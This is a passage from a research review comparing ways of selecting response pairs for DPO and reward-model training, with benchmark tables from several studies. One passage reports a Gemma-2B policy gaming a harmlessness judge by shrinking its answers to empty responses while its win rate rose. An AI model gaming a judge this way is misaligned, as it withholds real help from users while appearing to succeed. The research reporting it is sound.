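DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest possible gap within the bounds. Here that is B and D, with a gap of up to 5, even though the estimates for A and C are furthest apart. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each response between its bounds and keeps the response with the highest draw, then draws again and keeps the one with the lowest. In this example, it would choose A as the better response two thirds of the time and B otherwise, and C as the worse response two thirds of the time and D otherwise. Both rules favor large gaps while still trying responses whose predicted rewards are uncertain.

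The researchers compared these rules with seven others on the UltraFeedback prompts. For each rule, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and also trained a separate reward model. They tested the policies on school mathematics (GSM8K), instructions that a program can check (IFEval), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and AlpacaEval. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2. The table shows improvements in percentage points:

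| How the pair was chosen | Average quality gap (scores from 1 to 5) | Policy, all four benchmarks | Policy, without AlpacaEval | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of 30 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 31.8 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2.8 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.6 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| Random | 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 27.8 |
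| Best of four and a random other | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 28.7 |
| InfoMax (bandit) | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling (bandit) | 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB (bandit) | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 23.0 |

All nine rules used the same prompts, and eight of them also used the same response pool and judge. The exception is the delta learning rule, which always pairs responses from the same two Qwen models and labels the larger model's response the winner. Because the rules otherwise share the same setup, the table is the clearest evidence that the choice of pairs can greatly affect the policy.

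The dueling-bandit rules chose pairs that trained worse policies than random pairs did. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB search for the best response. They found excellent responses but paired them with others nearly as good, and the rejected responses averaged more than 4.5 out of 5. InfoMax chooses the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, which led it to pick responses from small models of erratic quality.

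AlpacaEval accounts for just over half of double reversed Thompson sampling's improvement over random pairs and 58% of DeltaUCB's. Without AlpacaEval, their leads fall from 8.1 to 4.7 points and from 7.4 to 3.1 points, respectively. Most of the remaining lead comes from TruthfulQA.

When the researchers ran the two new rules with five random seeds, the policies improved by an average of 11.4 and 10.1 points, still more than twice as much as with random pairs. But the reward models improved by only 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as with random pairs. The larger numbers in the table may partly reflect tuning, since the researchers chose each rule's settings by its results on the same benchmarks. On three other sets of prompts, with one run each, DeltaUCB's reward models beat those from random pairs by 2 to 4 points, while those from double reversed Thompson sampling ranged from 1 point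 worse to 4 points better.

Training a policy and training a reward model thus call for different pairs. Pairs from the two Qwen models produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. If one model always wins, a reward model can fit the labels by recognizing which model wrote each response, which helps little with responses from other sources. Random pairs from 30 models don't allow that shortcut. Because each set of pairs trained both a policy and a reward model, this comparison does isolate the effect of which one is being trained.

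### Choosing from the policy's own responses

Oh and colleagues generated all the responses from the policy being trained. Their selection method first keeps the prompts for which the policy's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in the reward that the policy itself implies. They compared this method with random selection, using the same number of labels.

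The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions only. The judges included DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model; Beaver, a safety-focused one; a strong Skywork reward model; and three versions of GPT-5. Each result is an average over three seeds. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. The researchers also measured the change in accuracy on standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, to detect damage to the model's general abilities.

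Random pairs gave the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. These seven show the range:

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
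| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 93% | 72% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| General, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 43% | 62% | −9.4 | −9.5 |
| General, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| General, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Training on random pairs worked better than training on selected pairs in all six comparisons judged by a GPT-5 model. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on selected pairs did not improve the policy according to two of the three GPT-5 judges, and barely improved it according to the third.

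A model could also reach a high win rate while its responses got much worse. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, while the win rate rose above 70%. An empty response is harmless, so a judge of harmlessness can rate it above a real answer.

Oh and colleagues identify Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task as the main exception to their negative result. With the Beaver and DeBERTa judges, random pairs led to large average benchmark losses and selected pairs did not. The losses varied so much between seeds that they probably came from one or two collapsed runs. But selected pairs also led to average losses of more than nine points in three of the 27 combinations, compared with six for random pairs. These are too few cases to show that selection makes collapse less likely.

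Selection raised the time for one cycle from 9 to 181 seconds, mostly to generate and score candidates. That is a large increase when a model supplies the labels almost for free. But three minutes of computing would probably cost much less than a batch of human labels, so the extra time would be easy to justify with human labelers if selection worked.

The researchers tested only one selection method, two sources of prompts, and models with at most 7 billion parameters. Their method chooses both prompts and pairs, so the experiment can't show which choice failed. The measure of predictability isn't divided by length, which probably favors prompts that call for long answers.

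### Choosing pairs for a reward model

Two other studies found that selection helps reward models. Shen and colleagues train a reward model, use it to choose the next batch of pairs, and retrain it on the new labels. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two rules based on classical experimental design gave the best and most stable results. They did better than choosing the pairs with the largest predicted gap or the pairs closest to a tie. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts improved efficiency further.

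Zhao and Jun choose the pair with the largest value of

(margin of error of the reward gap) − (size of the estimated gap)

A pair with an estimated gap of 0.2 and a margin of error of 0.5 scores 0.3, so its order is still in doubt. A pair with a gap of 2 and a margin of 1 scores −1 and needs no more labels. In theory, this rule can save many labels. Suppose 100 pairs each depend on a separate feature, and 99 have a gap of 1 and one has a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ordering every pair correctly takes about 10,000 labels if they are spread evenly and about 200 with this rule.

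They tested the rule on human-labeled pairs from HH-RLHF, training only a linear reward model on fixed embeddings from a small Gemma model. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the rule's pairs ordered more test pairs correctly than those trained on pairs selected at random or by four other rules. The reward models also picked the response they scored highest out of eight for each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated the new rule's picks higher on average than those of every competitor, although some of the confidence intervals for the differences included zero.

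Choosing only the closest pairs worked much worse on synthetic data. Those pairs all differed along the same direction, so the method used most of its labels on that direction and learned little about the others. Zhao and Jun's rule avoids this by also taking into account how uncertain each estimate is.

Neither study shows that selection improves a policy, and Zhao and Jun leave that as an open question. Other evidence suggests that a better reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two models as labelers for DPO. One scored 94 on a reward-model benchmark and the other 84, but the policy trained with the lower-scoring labeler did 1.4 points better.

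### Why selection worked in one study and not the other

Both studies seek large gaps rather than close calls, so the choice of target doesn't explain why their results conflict. Oh and colleagues describe their method as uncertainty-based, but its second step also picks the largest predicted gaps. The studies differ in the quality of the prediction. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the predictor started from a strong reward model that had already learned from a large preference dataset. Oh and colleagues used the reward implied by the policy, which is zero for every response before training begins and reflects only what the policy has learned since.

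The pool differs too. Thirty models of very different sizes produce many bad answers to pair with good ones, whereas one policy's responses tend to be about equally good. In the earlier comparison of model pools, double reversed Thompson sampling lost most of its benefit when it could choose only from the 15 largest models. That test isolates the pool's effect on one selection rule, but it doesn't include random pairs from the smaller pool, so it can't show how much of the rule's advantage over random pairs disappeared.

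Results from earlier sections suggest that a narrow pool isn't the whole explanation. Xiao and colleagues got large gains from the model's own responses when a separate reward model picked the best and worst of five. In the PILAF experiments, by contrast, pairing the best and worst of eight responses, as ranked by the policy's implied reward, barely improved on ordinary sampling. A policy's own responses can therefore differ enough in quality to make useful pairs, but its implied reward seems to be a poor way of finding them. Nobody has tested this directly by running both predictors on both pools.

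He et al. tested the effect of response source more cleanly, by keeping the distribution of quality gaps the same and changing only the sources. Pairs with one response from the policy and one from another model gave results 2.6 points better than pairs from the policy alone, and 1.4 points better than pairs from other models alone. These differences are real but much smaller than the disagreement between the two main studies.

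### Can a gap be too large?

A study by He and colleagues also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and used DPO, but they recommend moderate gaps between the paired responses' scores. A judge scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained on pairs with a small gap (1), a moderate gap (2 or 3), or a large gap (at least 4). Moderate gaps beat small ones by 1.3 points on average and large ones by 5.4. On AlpacaEval, their lead over large gaps was 7.4 points.

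This contradicts *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where the most successful rules chose pairs with even larger gaps. As a fraction of the scoring scale, a moderate gap in He and colleagues' experiment is about the same as the average gap within random pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The two judges may use their scales differently, but probably not enough to remove the conflict.

The prompts are a more likely reason. A prompt can produce a pair with a large gap only if its responses vary widely in quality. He and colleagues found separately that such prompts make worse training data than prompts whose responses have similar scores. They gave each group the same number of pairs but don't describe matching the prompts, so their test may have measured the effect of the prompts as well as the gap. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, every rule used the same prompts.

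They also compared pairs with similar gaps but different levels of quality. Pairs whose winner scored at least 8 gave results 9.4 points better than pairs whose winner scored 6 or less. This fits with delta learning better than it first appears to, because Geng and colleagues found that much weaker winners reduced the gain, even though better winners stopped helping once they were about as good as the policy's own answers. The successful rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* all chose winners that averaged at least 4.5 out of 5.

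### How much depends on the training method?

The *ActiveUltraFeedback* researchers also trained policies on the same pairs with IPO and with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference policy and adjusts for length. The improvements over four benchmarks were:

| How the pair was chosen | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 12.6 | 17.5 |
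| Best of four and a random other | 3.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| Random | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 13.7 | 9.8 | 14.5 |

Double reversed Thompson sampling beats random pairs by 8.1 points with DPO, 3.5 with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO. The SimPO lead could be chance, because SimPO results in a separate test had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds. Random pairs with SimPO beat every selection rule with DPO, but mostly because of AlpacaEval. Without AlpacaEval, double reversed Thompson sampling with DPO has the best result in the table.

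The DPO runs in *ActiveUltraFeedback* may have made poor use of ordinary pairs. When the paper trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the original Tülu 3 preference data, the model gained 4 points on GSM8K, 7 on IFEval and 5 on TruthfulQA. The official model trained on that data gained 8, 9 and 9 points in Geng and colleagues' tests, from almost identical starting scores. The gains were possibly smaller because *ActiveUltraFeedback* used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. If pairs with large quality gaps are easier to learn from, selection will look most valuable when training is weak.

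This means the large advantage in *ActiveUltraFeedback* may not carry over to other ways of training. It doesn't explain why Oh and colleagues found no benefit, because they also used DPO with LoRA.

### Labels and judges

Large gaps might help simply because judges make fewer mistakes on them. To test the effect of labels, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their pairs of Qwen responses, whose original labels always favored the larger model. GPT-4o disagreed with about a fifth of the original labels. The policy trained on the new labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the policy trained on the original ones. Since only the labels changed, this suggests that more careful labeling would add little for pairs like these.

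People may make more mistakes on close pairs than model judges do, which would strengthen the case for large gaps. None of the policy experiments in this section collected human labels, so they can't show how large that effect is.

The judge also affects which method appears to win. On general instructions, Oh and colleagues found that random pairs had the higher win rate for all three small models when DeBERTa was the judge, and selected pairs did when Skywork was. But changing the judge changed both the training labels and the final evaluation, so either could have caused the reversal. Scoring every policy with the same independent judge would separate the two effects.

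Benchmarks with checkable answers avoid the problem. Over five seeds, double reversed Thompson sampling raised GSM8K scores by 5.7 points, compared with 2.4 for a single run with random pairs. Selection gave no advantage on IFEval, where scores rose by 2.5 points with double reversed Thompson sampling and 2.8 with random pairs.
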